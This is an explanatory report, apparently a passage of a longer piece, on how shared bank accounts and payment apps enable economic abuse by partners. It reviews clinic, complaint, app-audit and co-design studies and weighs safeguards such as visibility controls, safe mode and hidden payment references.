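# Design safeguards against partner abuse in shared accounts and household AI agents

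## How does a shared account become a means of abuse?

Economic abuse is a form of domestic abuse in which one partner controls the other's money, or the things money buys, such as housing, food, transport and a phone. Much of it happens through ordinary bank accounts and payment apps. A partner whose name is on the account, or who knows the password, can watch the other's spending, empty the balance or run up debts without having to break in. Technology-abuse researchers, survivors and designers have therefore proposed changes to the accounts, so that features meant for two people who trust each other do less harm when one of them is abusive.

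### Economic abuse and its four aims

Under the UK's Domestic Abuse Act 2021, conduct counts as economic abuse if it has a "substantial adverse effect" on someone's ability to get, use or keep money or other property, or to obtain goods or services (Wilson-Garwood, 2025, *Counting the Cost*). Financial abuse is economic abuse that concerns money itself. A survivor is someone who has experienced or is experiencing abuse (some British sources write "victim-survivor"), and the abuser is the partner or former partner who carries it out. The couple need not live together, and the abuse can continue, or even start, after they separate.

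In *Paying the Price* (Bellini, 2023), 16 financial advocates, including victim support workers, family lawyers and financial planners, described four aims that abusers have for a partner's finances. The first is to exploit the survivor, for example by taking out a loan in her name because no lender would approve one in the abuser's own. The second is to monitor her, for example by following every transaction and restaurant visit. The third is to restrict her, for example by insisting on "handling" all the bills so that she has no say in whether they get paid. The fourth is to sabotage her, for example by filing card applications in her name to damage her credit score.

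A single act can serve more than one of these aims. The advocates thought restriction was the most common, and neither restriction nor sabotage has to make the abuser any money. Their account of motives is second-hand, since only five of the 16 passed on what clients had disclosed about the clients' own abusive behaviour. It does overlap with the three categories that the charity Surviving Economic Abuse takes from the researcher Nicola Sharp-Jeffs: restriction, exploitation and sabotage. Monitoring is not a separate category in that scheme. The omission matters for account design because monitoring is what a shared account makes easiest, and the advocates found it hard to prove that monitoring alone did harm.

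Bellini combined the interviews with case records from a technology-abuse clinic, where trained consultants help survivors find and stop abuse carried out through devices and accounts. The Clinic to End Tech Abuse, which began at Cornell University in 2018, is one such clinic in New York. Caseworkers refer survivors who are worried about technology, and volunteer consultants hold 60- to 90-minute appointments to look for signs of compromise and advise on what to change. Most clients have left the abuser or are leaving.

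### How common it is

Surviving Economic Abuse commissioned the pollster Ipsos to survey women across the UK. Wilson-Garwood, who wrote up the results, reports that one in seven had experienced at least one economically abusive behaviour from a partner or ex-partner in the previous 12 months, equivalent to 4.1 million women. Ipsos' *Almost one million UK women who experienced economic abuse* gives the share as 15%.

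Of all the women surveyed, 5% said a partner or ex-partner had controlled or restricted their access to their own bank account, equivalent to 1.2 million women. Four per cent said a partner had kept them from the login details of important accounts such as online banking or email, and 3% said a partner had denied them any information about a joint account. Four per cent reported that credit had been taken out in their name, either without their consent or because they were too frightened to refuse. Of the women who had experienced economic abuse, 23% said it had prevented them from leaving.

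The survey ran online from 25 October to 1 November 2024, and 2,849 women completed it. Ipsos drew them from a panel of people who had signed up to answer surveys, set quotas for age, region and working status, recruited additional women from ethnic minorities, and weighted the answers to match the population. This method is reasonable, but it does not produce a random sample. Women knew from the invitation that the questions were about abusive behaviour, which may have attracted some survivors and put off others. A woman whose partner controls her phone is also unlikely to be on an online panel. The headline figure includes anyone who reported even one abusive behaviour during the year, so an isolated theft counts the same as years of control. It excludes abuse that ended before that year.

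In Surviving Economic Abuse's *Survey findings* (2023), 416 of 2,072 women, or about one in five, reported experiencing economic abuse in the previous year. A different company, Opinium, conducted that poll with a different sample, so the lower figure a year later is poor evidence that abuse declined. In the United States, *What is Financial Abuse?*, a guide from the National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), gives a figure of 99%, but for domestic violence survivors, not all women.

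Some groups of women are more likely than others to experience economic abuse. Wilson-Garwood found that nearly two in five women aged 18 to 24, almost one in three Black, Asian and other ethnic minority women, and almost one in four disabled women had experienced it in the past year. Women with children were almost three times as likely to report it as women without. Ethnic minority women (12%), disabled women (9%) and women with children (9%) were also more likely than women overall (5%) to say that a partner had controlled their access to their own bank account.

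Much less is known about men. Wilson-Garwood says the Ipsos survey did not include them because domestic abuse disproportionately affects women, but accepts that men may be affected too. *The Digital-Safety Risks of Financial Technologies for Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Bellini, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives broader figures for partner violence of every kind, which affects about a third of women, a sixth of men and half of non-binary and transgender people over a lifetime. These figures cannot be turned into a rate of economic abuse, but they show that safeguards cannot assume a male abuser and a female survivor.

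### Holders, authorised users and people who know the password

A joint account is in the names of two or more people, each of whom can normally use all of it. MoneyHelper, the UK's government-backed money guidance service, warns that every holder can withdraw or spend whenever they like and is responsible for the overdraft, and that a holder would have "no rights if the other person spent all the money". Similarly, in the United States, the federal consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, says in *A joint checking account owner took all the money out* that either person can in most circumstances withdraw the money and close the account, although state law may offer some protection. Some British banks offer accounts on which all holders must agree, but these are the exception.

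Joint account holders are responsible for the account's debt regardless of who spent the money. The terms of Monzo, a British app-based bank, make them "individually and jointly liable", so the bank can pursue either or both of them and take what it is owed from either one's Monzo accounts. If a couple has £1,000 in a joint account and an agreed overdraft of £500, one partner can withdraw £1,500, and the bank may then ask the other to repay the £500.

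Royal, Wiper and Barros Pena (2025), in *Designing Out Economic Abuse in the UK Banking Industry*, describe how abusers use joint accounts. Some create debts for which the survivor is liable. Some withdraw large sums although they have paid nothing in. Others press a partner into having only the joint account while keeping their own money elsewhere, which lets them see all of the partner's finances while hiding their own.

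An authorised user is someone whom the account holder allows to use an account, most often a credit card, without becoming an owner of it. The Government of Canada's *Joint credit cards* explains that an authorised user does not have to repay the balance, whereas two people who apply for a card together are equally responsible. A survivor who adds a partner as an authorised user therefore owes whatever that partner spends. Being the authorised user is no safer for a survivor. One woman in Bellini's case records was an authorised user on her ex-husband's credit account and relied on it when she could not work; he repeatedly threatened to remove her if she upset him.

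Someone who only knows the password has no right to the account, but may be the hardest of the three to expose because the login is correct and often comes from the usual phone. One survivor in the same records complained that her abuser had bought furniture through her shopping account, and the company told her the purchase looked fine.

A survivor's options depend on the kind of access the abuser has. The survivor can change a password, at least in principle. NNEDV advises that an account holder may be able to revoke an authorised user's access. No setting removes a lawful co-owner, and NNEDV advises that a joint account may have to be closed and replaced.

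### Why protection against strangers fails

Most account security is designed to keep strangers out, but an abusive partner may already have access. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018), based on focus groups with survivors and interviews with professionals in New York, describes a "UI-bound adversary", an attacker who uses only a product's normal user interface (UI), often with the victim's own device or password. This person may force a partner to unlock a phone and then read its history, or sign in from elsewhere by answering the security questions. Neither method requires malicious code or powers that an ordinary user lacks. Bellini and colleagues later applied the idea to banking and payment apps, where abusive and legitimate use are often impossible to tell apart.

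Security specialists had given little thought to domestic abusers. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) cites a review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security. Together, those analyses covered 29 kinds of attacker and 100 kinds of threat, but they almost entirely omitted domestic abusers. The article explains why the usual defences fail when the attacker is a partner, relative or close friend.

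Some defences rely on secrets that partners share. Banks check identity by asking for a previous address, a mother's maiden name or a pet's name, which a spouse is likely to know. Other defences rely on physical distance. A one-time code sent to a phone stops a thief in another city, but not someone at home who can read the locked screen. Fingerprint locks can fail in the same way. Levy and Schneier mention a woman who unlocked her husband's phone by placing his hand on the reader while he slept. Someone who lives in the house also has time to keep guessing. Ten thousand possible combinations may deter a burglar, but Schneier recalls working through those of a padlock at home as a child.

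The problem is harder when the abuser has authority over the device or account. An abuser may own the phone, pay for the family plan or be a full account holder, so a security system has no intrusion to detect. Hutchings observes in *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox* that in partner violence the threat is often the administrator, whose commands the system is built to carry out. Coercion has much the same effect, because a website cannot detect that a customer entering the right password is doing so under threat.

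Fraud controls are designed to detect theft, and one common sign of theft is spending that does not fit the customer, such as a purchase in an unfamiliar country. In Bellini's cases, the abusers' transactions often fell within the survivor's normal pattern. Levy and Schneier argue that people who attack those close to them generally want knowledge of the other person's behaviour, and possibly control over it, more than money. This changes which data need protecting. An abusive partner may care less about an account number than about the name and location of the shop where a payment took place, and advocates told Bellini that some survivors had started paying in cash for this reason.

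Changing the password, the standard advice after an ordinary account breach, can endanger a survivor because an abuser who loses access may respond with violence. Advocates therefore sometimes advise survivors to leave the access in place for the time being.

### Safety by design

Safety by design means anticipating and reducing misuse while a product is being designed, before anyone reports harm. In one method, proposed by Freed and colleagues, a security or privacy engineer works through a feature's screens from an abuser's point of view before release and documents every way to harm a partner. Their example is an app that shows the user's recent locations on its welcome page. This may be of little use to ordinary users but would be very useful to an abuser, so little would be lost by removing it. A company that keeps such a feature can at least add a setting, or warn the organisations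 that support survivors.

Levy and Schneier point out that the function that lets a parent follow a child's online activity also lets one spouse follow the other's. They ask designers to weigh intimate threats against other goals, without always giving those threats priority. Banks face the same trade-off, because most couples who share an account want to see what is in it and pay bills without delay. According to Royal and colleagues, many existing responses to economic abuse come only after the harm, so they brought survivors and bank staff together to design preventive ones.

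Proposals from this field fall into five kinds of safeguard. An abuser who uses the same account will have every one of them too.

- Control over what each user sees would let a partner keep some balances, transactions or personal details out of the other's view.
- Notice of access changes would alert people when someone adds a fingerprint, device, phone number or authorised user to an account.
- Approval by both partners would hold a joint transfer, perhaps only above a certain amount, until each of them had agreed to it.
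- An activity log would record who looked at the account or changed something in it, and when.
- Safe ways to leave would allow a survivor to separate money, debts and access without needing the abuser's cooperation or revealing a new address.

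## What evidence lies behind the recommendations?

Four studies published between 2023 and 2025 support much of the case for these safeguards. Two collected reports of harm, one from a clinic's records and the other from complaints to a regulator. A third team tested 30 banking and payment apps as an abuser might use them. In the most recent study, survivors and bank employees designed changes together. The studies show in detail how abusers misuse accounts, but none of the researchers measured whether a safeguard reduced abuse among couples who used it.

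### Records from a technology-abuse clinic

Bellini began with existing case files from the Clinic to End Tech Abuse, where she was a consultant and part of the leadership. The clinic's leaders advised her to use the files before asking any client to describe the abuse again. She searched them three times between October 2021 and August 2022 for words related to money and financial abuse, then read the results and discarded irrelevant cases. This left 174 consultations with 158 survivors seen between 2018 and 2022, and about 45,000 words describing what had happened to them. She also interviewed the 16 financial advocates, for 35 to 65 minutes each, about the attacks and the likely motives for them.

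She used this material to compile a list of 34 kinds of attack, ten of which Freed and colleagues had already identified. She sorted them mainly by how the abuser gets access to the money. Some abusers already have permission, because they own the account or the survivor has made them an authorised user. Others break into an account that belongs to the survivor alone, for example by resetting the password or opening a password manager. A few survivors had not realised that their browser was saving their bank logins.

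Other attacks require no access to an account. One abuser falsely reported that a survivor was misusing her state benefits, and the payments stopped. Many abusers relied on deception or identity theft. One husband phoned his wife's employer with the "correct" details for what he called their joint account, and took two weeks of her salary. The last group is physical and includes stealing bank letters or taking the phone that a survivor needs to log in.

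For each attack, Bellini noted what the abuser needed, such as physical access to a device, confidential information or the involvement of a third party. Designers can use these notes to see which step a safeguard might block. The notes also show how much a shared account's settings cannot prevent. The salary theft, for instance, depended on an employer who changed the payment details without checking with the employee.

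Bellini's main recommendation is that consent should be specific and informed, so that the user would have to approve each new financial activity or change to an existing one. Financial companies usually infer a customer's consent when someone has logged in and confirmed a payment. Under her proposal, sharing a password or adding a partner to an account would not count as agreement to everything the partner later did with it. For survivors who have lost access to their devices, she suggests that companies could ask for approval by non-technical means.

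A request for the survivor's approval would help most when an abuser acts in secret. In a few of the clinic's cases, an abuser had moved the survivor's subscriptions to more expensive versions, and the survivors noticed only months later. A request might have revealed the change at once. It would help less if the abuser had the survivor's phone and could approve the request, or frightened her into approving it. Bellini accepts that it is difficult to obtain consent that is voluntary, informed, easy to give and reversible, and she did not test a way to obtain it.

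Bellini also suggests that companies could look for signs of the life changes that advocates linked to escalating abuse, such as a new address, legal fees or a change in income. Staff could learn to recognise phrases such as having "no privacy" over spending. Both ideas depend on the company making contact safely, and she warns that a badly handled alert could put a survivor in more danger if her abuser is watching her.

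The records are good evidence that these attacks happen, since one well-described case is enough to show that an attack is possible, but they are poor evidence of how often the attacks happen. Bellini writes of "some" or "many" survivors and does not count the cases of each attack. Most of the survivors were English-speaking women, and all had reached a specialist service. The keyword search may have missed relevant cases. Survivors also sometimes had to infer who was responsible, although many had received a security alert or a taunt from the abuser that supported their account.

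### Complaints to an American regulator

Many survivors never reach a clinic. Bhattacharya, Lee and colleagues (*Shortchanged*, 2024) looked for them among the complaints that customers send to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) about banks, lenders and credit bureaus. The CFPB removes personal details and publishes the customer's written account if the customer agrees, and more than half do.

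The researchers downloaded 2,760,540 complaints in June 2022 and kept the 973,860 that included a written account. They then searched these for complaints in which a word for a partner, such as "ex-husband", appeared within ten words of a term for financial abuse. Two people read the 1,179 matches and kept 288.

A word search finds only the wording that researchers think of in advance, so the researchers also used a language model to convert each complaint into an embedding, a series of numbers that is similar for complaints with similar meanings. A second program then grouped similar complaints. Five of the researchers read samples from the groups that contained the most known cases, added any new cases to the collection and repeated the process. After six rounds they had 513 complaints, including 221 that the original search rule would have missed. They removed duplicates and resubmissions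 and analysed the remaining 464.

Only one of the 464 complainants called the experience "financial abuse". A bank that relied on customers to use the term would therefore miss almost all of them.

Ex-husbands appeared in 32.3% of the complaints, ex-wives in 24.3%, ex-boyfriends in 6.9% and ex-girlfriends in 4.3%. One complainant discovered a credit card they had never opened, and their wife admitted hiding the online statements for three years. Another said an ex-girlfriend had copied a card's details and used them to shop online. The bank began refunding the money but reversed its decision because she had lived in the same household.

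These percentages do not measure how often men and women abuse their partners. Nobody knows what share of survivors of either sex complains to the regulator, and a complaint about one disputed debt counts the same as a complaint about years of control. Divorce came up in 45.7% of the complaints, and people dividing debts with a former spouse have a reason to blame the other side. Still, there are too many complaints against ex-wives to treat them as oddities.

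The most common attack, with 186 complaints, was opening a bank or credit account in the complainant's name. Another 141 complaints concerned what the researchers call negligence, meaning someone's failure to make agreed or court-ordered payments, such as child support. Identity theft accounted for 53. Rarer attacks included falsely disputing card payments (11), requesting the complainant's credit report (6) and secretly filing for bankruptcy (6). Only four complaints were about being shut out of an account. Bhattacharya and colleagues caution against using these counts to infer how common each type of attack is in general.

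The counts still matter for choosing safeguards. Hiding transactions or requiring two people to approve a transfer would not stop someone from opening a new credit card in a partner's name, because doing so does not require their joint account. Notifying the partner might, if the notice arrived before the lender opened the account and the abuser could not intercept it. Account design can do little about unpaid child support.

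The advocates Bellini interviewed thought restriction was abusers' most common aim, but few of these complaints are about blocked access. The source of the data probably explains much of the difference. People complain to a financial regulator when they have a bill or a damaged credit record to dispute, and monitoring a partner's transactions produces neither. The complaints are therefore useful evidence on debt but poor evidence on monitoring.

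Thirteen complainants reported thefts totalling $671,035. In 101 cases, an abuser had opened accounts in someone's name without their knowledge, with debts totalling $656,256, or about $6,500 per case. The complainants supplied these figures, and the researchers did not check them against bank records.

Companies often failed to recognise what had happened. In one case, an ex-boyfriend stole a phone, turned off the notifications and sent himself $10,000. The payment company decided the transfer was not fraudulent because the two had paid each other before. Staff told other complainants to take the matter up with the abuser. One woman was told to file a police report but feared her husband would hurt her if she did. Companies also demanded proof that complainants could not easily obtain.

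Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend a "safety checkup", a guided review of the people and devices with access to an account. They modeled it on Apple's Safety Check, which helps iPhone users review the data they share and the devices signed in to their account. A bank's version could also list branch visits and phone calls, which could expose someone who had posed as the customer. They also propose a shared evidence log that would list what a customer must show for each kind of attack and keep the documents together. The researchers built neither tool. The checkup would need care, because an abuser may notice the loss of access when a survivor removes a device.

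The researchers began with keywords from earlier studies, so their method favours kinds of abuse they already knew about. They did not interview survivors. People may exaggerate in a complaint, or stay silent because they are afraid. Payment apps rarely appear, which the researchers attribute to the CFPB's focus on larger companies. Four of the five authors worked for JPMorgan Chase, a bank with an interest in how banks' treatment of customers is judged. The fifth was Bellini, whose list of attacks was one of the team's starting points for sorting the complaints. Agreement between the two studies is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between separate teams would be.

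### Trying out 30 apps as an abuser

Accounts of past abuse cannot show which features of a particular app make abuse easier. Between February 2022 and January 2023, Bellini and colleagues examined 13 banking apps and 17 payment apps, which people use to send money to one another. They first reviewed ten earlier papers and listed 16 kinds of harm to look for. They then went through each app screen by screen, using only its normal functions. They imagined one abuser who could unlock the survivor's phone and another who had no access to it and could act only from a distance.

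The researchers used their own phones and accounts. They chose banking apps that members of the team already used, because opening new bank accounts could have left marks on their credit records. These included the apps of six of the ten largest American consumer banks, as well as Monzo, Revolut and Starling.

Logging in was harder on the banking apps than on the payment apps. Twelve of the 13 banking apps asked by default for a second proof of identity, while eight of the 17 payment apps accepted a username and password alone on a trusted device. Monzo emailed its customers a login link, which an abuser with access to the survivor's email could use. None of the payment apps asked for a fingerprint or face scan when a logged-in user returned to the app, so anyone who picked up the unlocked phone could see the account. The payment apps also gave no warning when someone added a fingerprint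 to the phone.

Four banking apps (American Express, Monzo, Revolut and Starling) and four payment apps (Cash App, Revolut, Venmo and Wise) displayed the PIN for the customer's card. An abuser who got into one of these apps could learn the PIN and use the card at a cash machine. Several apps also let the user see and change a PIN without another check.

Eleven of the 13 banking apps, and the same four payment apps, let the user freeze a card immediately without a further check. This helps someone who has just lost a wallet, but an abuser can also use it to stop a survivor's card from working while she is trying to pay for food. Bellini and colleagues suggest first asking a question that only the customer should be able to answer. That would slow down victims of ordinary theft, and a partner may know the answer, as with other security questions.

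The researchers also put obscenities and suggestive emojis in the message field of test payments. None of the 30 apps stopped them. Twenty-two allowed payments of less than a dollar, so an abuser could send many messages at little cost. Among the banking apps, only Monzo and Starling let customers limit, report or block someone who was sending or requesting money. Four of the payment apps let users block another user.

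Seventeen apps filtered messages in some way, but not for abuse. Wise, for example, rejected special characters. Even a filter designed to catch abuse can miss it. One survivor told Royal and colleagues that her former partner's bank would have closed his account if he had sworn at her in a payment message. Its software did not detect the abuse in the messages he did send, because their meaning was personal to her.

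The companies' terms offered victims little help after abuse had occurred. The team reviewed the terms of 16 of the 17 payment apps, as the other had shut down. Eleven held the account owner responsible for anything another person did with the owner's login. Only five prohibited harassment. Bellini and colleagues recommend that companies not hold customers responsible for actions taken under coercion or without consent. Unlike a change to an app's interface, this would change who bears the loss.

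The researchers checked their findings by interviewing 12 professionals, eight from support organisations and four from financial companies. Each discussed three fictional cases based on the audit. Nine had not known about the weak logins on payment apps, although several recognised the cases from their work. One described an abuser who saw a notification that his partner had received birthday money, and whose fingerprint was already registered on her phone.

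The interviewees also disagreed about what to do. Ten of the 12 wanted more monitoring and notifications. Seven favored adapting protections that companies already had, such as the "trusted contact" whom a company can call if it suspects that someone is exploiting an older customer. A consumer lawyer objected that survivors rarely have a contact who is free of the abuser's influence. The limited identity checks on payment apps help abusers impersonate a partner, but support workers had also seen survivors use these apps to hide money for an escape, so stricter checks could prevent both uses.

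Five of the professionals said they would need figures on how common or severe the attacks were to make a business case for change. The audit could not supply these figures because it showed only what a person could do with a particular version of an app. The companies may also have changed their apps since January 2023. All the companies received the results, and one consumer security team said it would consider this type of attacker in its annual reviews. The banks were chosen partly for convenience, so a figure such as 11 out of 13 describes only those apps.

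JPMorgan Chase helped fund this study, Bellini's work on the clinic records, and her part in the study of complaints. The audit included the bank's own app. The three American studies thus share an author and a funder, so the fourth is more valuable for coming from a different team in another country.

### Designing changes with survivors and bank employees

Royal and colleagues recruited six women who had experienced economic abuse through banking and six employees of five banks. Four of the employees worked on support for vulnerable customers and two on product design. The researchers divided the participants into two groups, each with three survivors and three bank employees. Both groups took part in three sessions between January and May 2025. The first two were two-hour online sessions, and the last was a four-hour meeting in London.

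In the first session, the participants discussed cards that summarised existing research. In the second, they worked through an illustrated story about a fictional survivor and rewrote each scene so that it ended better for her. In one scene, the bank revealed the survivor's new address by sending both partners the closing statement for a joint account. In the third session, pairs and small teams invented changes to banking and chose the ones that mattered most to them.

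They then revised these ideas with six questions, which the researchers had adapted from the work of Eva PenzeyMoog, the author of *Design for Safety* (2021):

- Consent: does the survivor explicitly agree to this, and can she keep deciding whether to agree?
- Control: does it keep her informed and help her regain power over her money?
- Human support: can she speak to a person if she wants to?
- Trauma: could it distress her or bring back the trauma?
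- Inclusion: can she use it if she is not confident with technology?
- Safety: could an abuser use it to cause harm?

The questions can conflict. Repeatedly asking a survivor for consent gives her more control but also creates more messages for an abuser to find. The list does not resolve such conflicts, and participants had limited time to work through it. It still affected the results. One bank employee said the group had definitely changed some of its ideas after seeing the questions.

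The survivors from both groups voted on eight shortlisted ideas. Each had five votes and could spread them out or give them all to one idea. The bank employees did not vote. The researchers combined the four ideas with the most votes into two proposals. The first would make it easier for survivors to tell their bank about abuse and would have the bank look for signs of it in account data, with a person checking each case. The second would allow a bank to split the balance of a joint account, require both holders to agree to larger withdrawals and give every new joint customer information about economic abuse.

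The report does not say how many votes each idea received. The second proposal combines several measures, so the result also does not show whether the survivors cared more about splitting the balance or approving withdrawals.

Some ideas outside the final two deserve attention. One was a "safe mode" that would hide chosen information from anyone using the ordinary login. Another was a "don't lend to me" flag. The bank would pause any credit application made in the customer's name and give a standard explanation that did not reveal the flag. The flag addresses the attack that appeared most often in the American complaints, at least where the lender can see it. Unless banks shared the information, an abuser could get around the flag by applying to a different bank.

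The workshop combined knowledge that neither side had alone. A bank employee explained that banks are most suspicious of the first payment to a new person and become less so as payments are repeated. But when a customer is being coerced, repeated and growing payments to a partner may mean that the control is getting worse. Software that learns to treat these payments as normal would miss the escalation.

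The twelve participants in Royal and colleagues' study were too few to represent survivors or banks, and were not meant to. Most of the survivors already worked with the charity Surviving Economic Abuse, and the researchers required them to be safe enough to take part, for example by no longer being in the relationship. Someone who still lives with an abuser may worry more about whether the abuser will notice a new setting. Some bank employees admitted that they had sometimes left out practical obstacles to avoid discouraging the survivors, so the ideas may be harder to carry out than the discussions suggested. Royal works for the charity, which offers paid advice to financial companies on this kind of design.

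### Support for each safeguard

In the table below, "observed harm" means that people described the problem the safeguard is meant to address. "Expert opinion" means that researchers or professionals recommended the safeguard or something close to it. No row lists a test of a safeguard, because none of the four studies included one.

| Safeguard | Who proposed it | Kind of support | Main evidence |
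|---|---|---|---|
| Control over what each user sees | Survivors and bank employees working with Royal and colleagues | Observed harm; design workshop | Bellini recorded abusers following their partners' spending. |
| Notice of access changes | Bellini and colleagues | Observed harm; expert opinion | An abuser used his own fingerprint to get into his partner's phone. Ten of 12 professionals wanted more monitoring and notifications. |
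| Approval by both partners | Survivors and bank employees working with Royal and colleagues | Observed harm; design workshop | One survivor's husband emptied their joint account every Friday. The idea formed part of a proposal that survivors prioritised. |
| An activity log | Bhattacharya and colleagues, as part of a safety checkup | Observed harm; expert opinion | Complainants struggled to document what an abuser had done. |
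| Safe ways to leave | Survivors and bank employees working with Royal and colleagues | Observed harm; design workshop | One complainant's bank would not remove the complainant from a joint account after a divorce. Splitting the balance formed part of a proposal that survivors prioritised. |

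## What should each partner be able to see?

Joint account holders normally see the same balance and the same list of payments. A visibility control would let one of them keep some of this from the other, or keep a personal account from a partner who picks up the phone. An abuser can exploit at least six kinds of information, each in a different way:

- The existence of an account: an abuser who finds a savings account may demand the money or realise that his partner plans to leave.
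- Its balance: he can judge from this whether she could afford to go.
- Single transactions: one payment to a divorce lawyer can reveal a plan, even if everything else on the statement is ordinary.
- Locations: WEstjustice, a community legal centre, told an Australian inquiry that abusers use joint-account transactions to track a partner's movements, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Financial providers*.
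- Payment messages: the sender of a bank transfer can attach a short text, which British banks call a payment reference.
- Personal details: an address or phone number can help an abuser find a partner who has left.

Payment messages differ from the rest because the abuser already knows what they contain, and it is the survivor who wants to avoid seeing them. Royal and colleagues note that 21% of the women in the Ipsos survey who had experienced economic abuse in the past year had received offensive, threatening or unwanted payment messages.

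### Separate logins and separate money

A bank cannot show two partners different information if they share a password. The former bank executive Catherine Fitzpatrick wants every joint account to have separate passwords, logins and portals from the start. *Banks need to help protect women from financial abuse* (Fennell) reports that the aim is to make it simpler and safer to separate if the relationship ends. Separate logins make it harder for one partner to be the only person with access, but they do not hide anything in the joint account, and an abuser can still demand the other partner's password.

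The Australian parliamentary committee that ran the inquiry recommended making separate access a legal requirement and requiring banks to ensure that each holder knew, and had agreed to, what the other would see. That agreement may mean little if the couple open the account together and one of them is already afraid. For joint mortgages, participants in Royal and colleagues' workshop suggested asking each person alone, by video call or in person, whether they consent, and asking again every year. Banks could do the same for joint accounts, though it would take staff time.

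Couples can also share less in the first place. The Australian app-based bank Up (2021) offers a shared account called 2Up alongside each partner's personal accounts. Both partners see every transaction in the shared account, but their personal accounts stay private. More than half of the early users had never had a joint account before, which suggests that couples like the arrangement but doesn't show that it reduces abuse. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, has published a demonstration of a similar prototype, in which a shared payment layer connects two individual accounts that could, in principle, be at different banks.

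These designs remove much of the need to hide things. But they assume each partner has some money outside the shared account, and some abusers insist that a partner keep none.

### Safe mode and secret accounts

The workshop's "safe mode" would give a customer two views of her online banking. She would sign in with a stronger check than usual and choose what anyone using the ordinary login could see. She could remove an escape fund from the list of accounts, or hide her balance or the locations of her transactions. She could also block applications for new products and changes to her personal details. If someone walked in while she was using safe mode, she could close it with a fast exit button, and would need the stronger login to return.

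Royal and colleagues think banks could build such settings, although the banks would have to pay for the software. Some banks already let customers block gambling payments, so accounts that work differently for different people are not new.

A narrower proposal is a secret account, hidden from the ordinary view, where the survivor would put money aside. Her transfers to it could be hidden too, but this is difficult because the remaining figures still have to add up. Suppose she starts the month with £500 in her ordinary account, receives £2,000 in wages, spends £1,800 on things her partner can see and moves £100 to the secret account. Her ordinary account now holds £600, but the entries he can see add up to £700.

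The bank could display £700, but if she had no overdraft, a £650 payment would look affordable and then fail. It could display no balance, but her partner might ask why. Money that never enters the visible account, such as pay from an extra job, would not create this problem.

### Spending alerts and payment messages

The workshop proposed giving joint account holders more choice over what the other holder receives, such as instant spending notifications. An instant alert about a pharmacy purchase shows an abuser where his partner is now. Without the alert, he would learn that she had been there only when he saw the monthly statement. Turning it off would give her some privacy without hiding the spending from someone who may have to pay for it.

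It is hard to decide who should control spending alerts on a joint account. If each holder controls the alerts about their own spending, an abuser can empty the account without his partner being warned. She cannot stop him from monitoring her spending if each holder controls only the alerts they receive. A bank could let holders silence alerts for small purchases but always send them for large withdrawals, though an abuser might then make many small ones. Alerts also have to reach both people. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that some abusers had registered their own phone number for both holders, so only the abuser was alerted to unusual activity.

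Starling Bank lets customers hide the messages that come with payments. Its *Helping economic abuse survivors with our new feature, 'Hide references'* (2023) explains that the customer opens a payment from the sender and taps "Hide", and the app stops showing references from that sender's account on past and future payments. The money still arrives, which matters if it is child maintenance. Starling cannot alter old statements, but it leaves the messages out of new ones while the setting is on. FStech's *Starling launches feature to help survivors of economic abuse* reports that at launch the feature was available on personal sterling current accounts and customers could reverse it.

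One survivor, whom Starling calls Rebecca, received court-ordered child maintenance from her ex-partner in small instalments. His payment references reminded her of times he had abused her, but they looked harmless to anyone else, and her bank never flagged them. With a button to hide references, she does not have to convince anyone that the words are abusive.

The survivor has to receive at least one message before she can use the button to hide the rest, and an abuser can start again from another account. Nationwide's *What are payment references?* tells customers to repeat the steps for each of the sender's accounts. Nationwide's version covers only payments received since 18 March 2026. It passes the customer's choice on to other companies' apps through Open Banking, the system customers use to share their account data, but an app that has saved older data may still show the message.

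Other people may see the messages as well. Commonwealth Bank told the Australian inquiry that a survivor may have to show a lender or landlord statements that contain the abusive messages. A man in a 2025 British decision, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5710630*, had a milder version of this problem. His friends wrote abusive jokes in the payment references when they paid him football fees through Settle Up, a payment-link service that another company provides to Starling customers. He was applying for a mortgage, and Starling could not hide the references or remove them from his statements.

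The ombudsman thought the man could reasonably ask his friends to stop, or to pay by ordinary bank transfer instead. The ombudsman also noted that the man was not upset and was not a victim of economic abuse. The decision therefore does not settle what a bank owes a survivor, who is unlikely to solve the problem by asking her abuser to stop.

### An abuser who demands to see safe mode

Safe mode works best against an abuser who has never heard of it. But a bank would have to tell its customers about it, and some of them are abusers. An abuser who knows about safe mode can order his partner to open it while he watches.

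A stronger login does not protect a victim if her abuser can get her to pass it. A financial counsellor told the Australian inquiry about an older woman whose daughter held up a phone to scan the woman's face, got into her banking app and took out loans. Security questions about recent transactions are no safer, since a joint account holder can look up the answers. The workshop participants wanted banks to stop using a customer's financial history as proof of identity.

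The survivor could say that she had never set up safe mode, and her abuser might believe her if every customer had the same button and the ordinary view looked complete. A bank could also give her a second password that opened a harmless version of safe mode, but an abuser who knew about that option could keep demanding the real password. If refusing would put her in danger, a hidden view in the app may be less safe than keeping money somewhere he does not know about.

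An abuser might also set up safe mode before his partner does. With her phone and password, he could register his own stronger login, hide her savings from her and block changes to her details. She would then have to persuade the bank that she was the real customer. Setting up safe mode therefore needs a check that he cannot pass alone, and the bank needs trained staff who can reverse the setup. One survivor in the workshop thought trained people would be better than an app at telling who was abusing whom, although she knew that abusers may present themselves as victims.

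### A survivor saving to leave

A survivor who is saving to leave has to hide the account itself. She can open one at another bank, but that bank may ask for identity documents, and workshop participants said abusers often have access to a partner's passport. A secret account at her existing bank might be easier to open because the bank has already checked who she is.

A partner could still discover the account outside the app, through a letter, a new card or an email receipt. The workshop's proposed "safe correspondence address" would let a customer have her post sent to a friend, a relative, a PO box or the local branch. Other companies' apps could also reveal the account. Australia's Customer Owned Banking Association told the inquiry that the country's data-sharing law, the Consumer Data Right, makes it easier for an abuser to follow all of a partner's accounts. A secret account would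 have to stay out of that shared data as well as the bank's own app.

A woman who leaves an abusive partner may have to give him her account details so that he can pay child maintenance. Those details could reveal roughly where she lives, because the sort code, a six-digit number that identifies a British bank or branch, can point to a particular area. Lloyds, HSBC and Barclays offer sort codes without a geographical link, according to Which?'s *6 banking changes needed to help victims of financial abuse*.

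If her wages go into a joint account, none of these measures solves the main problem, which is that her partner can see her move money out to save it. The bank could hide where the money went, but he owns the account too, so it could not hide the withdrawal without concealing a change in his own balance.

### Three years of hidden statements

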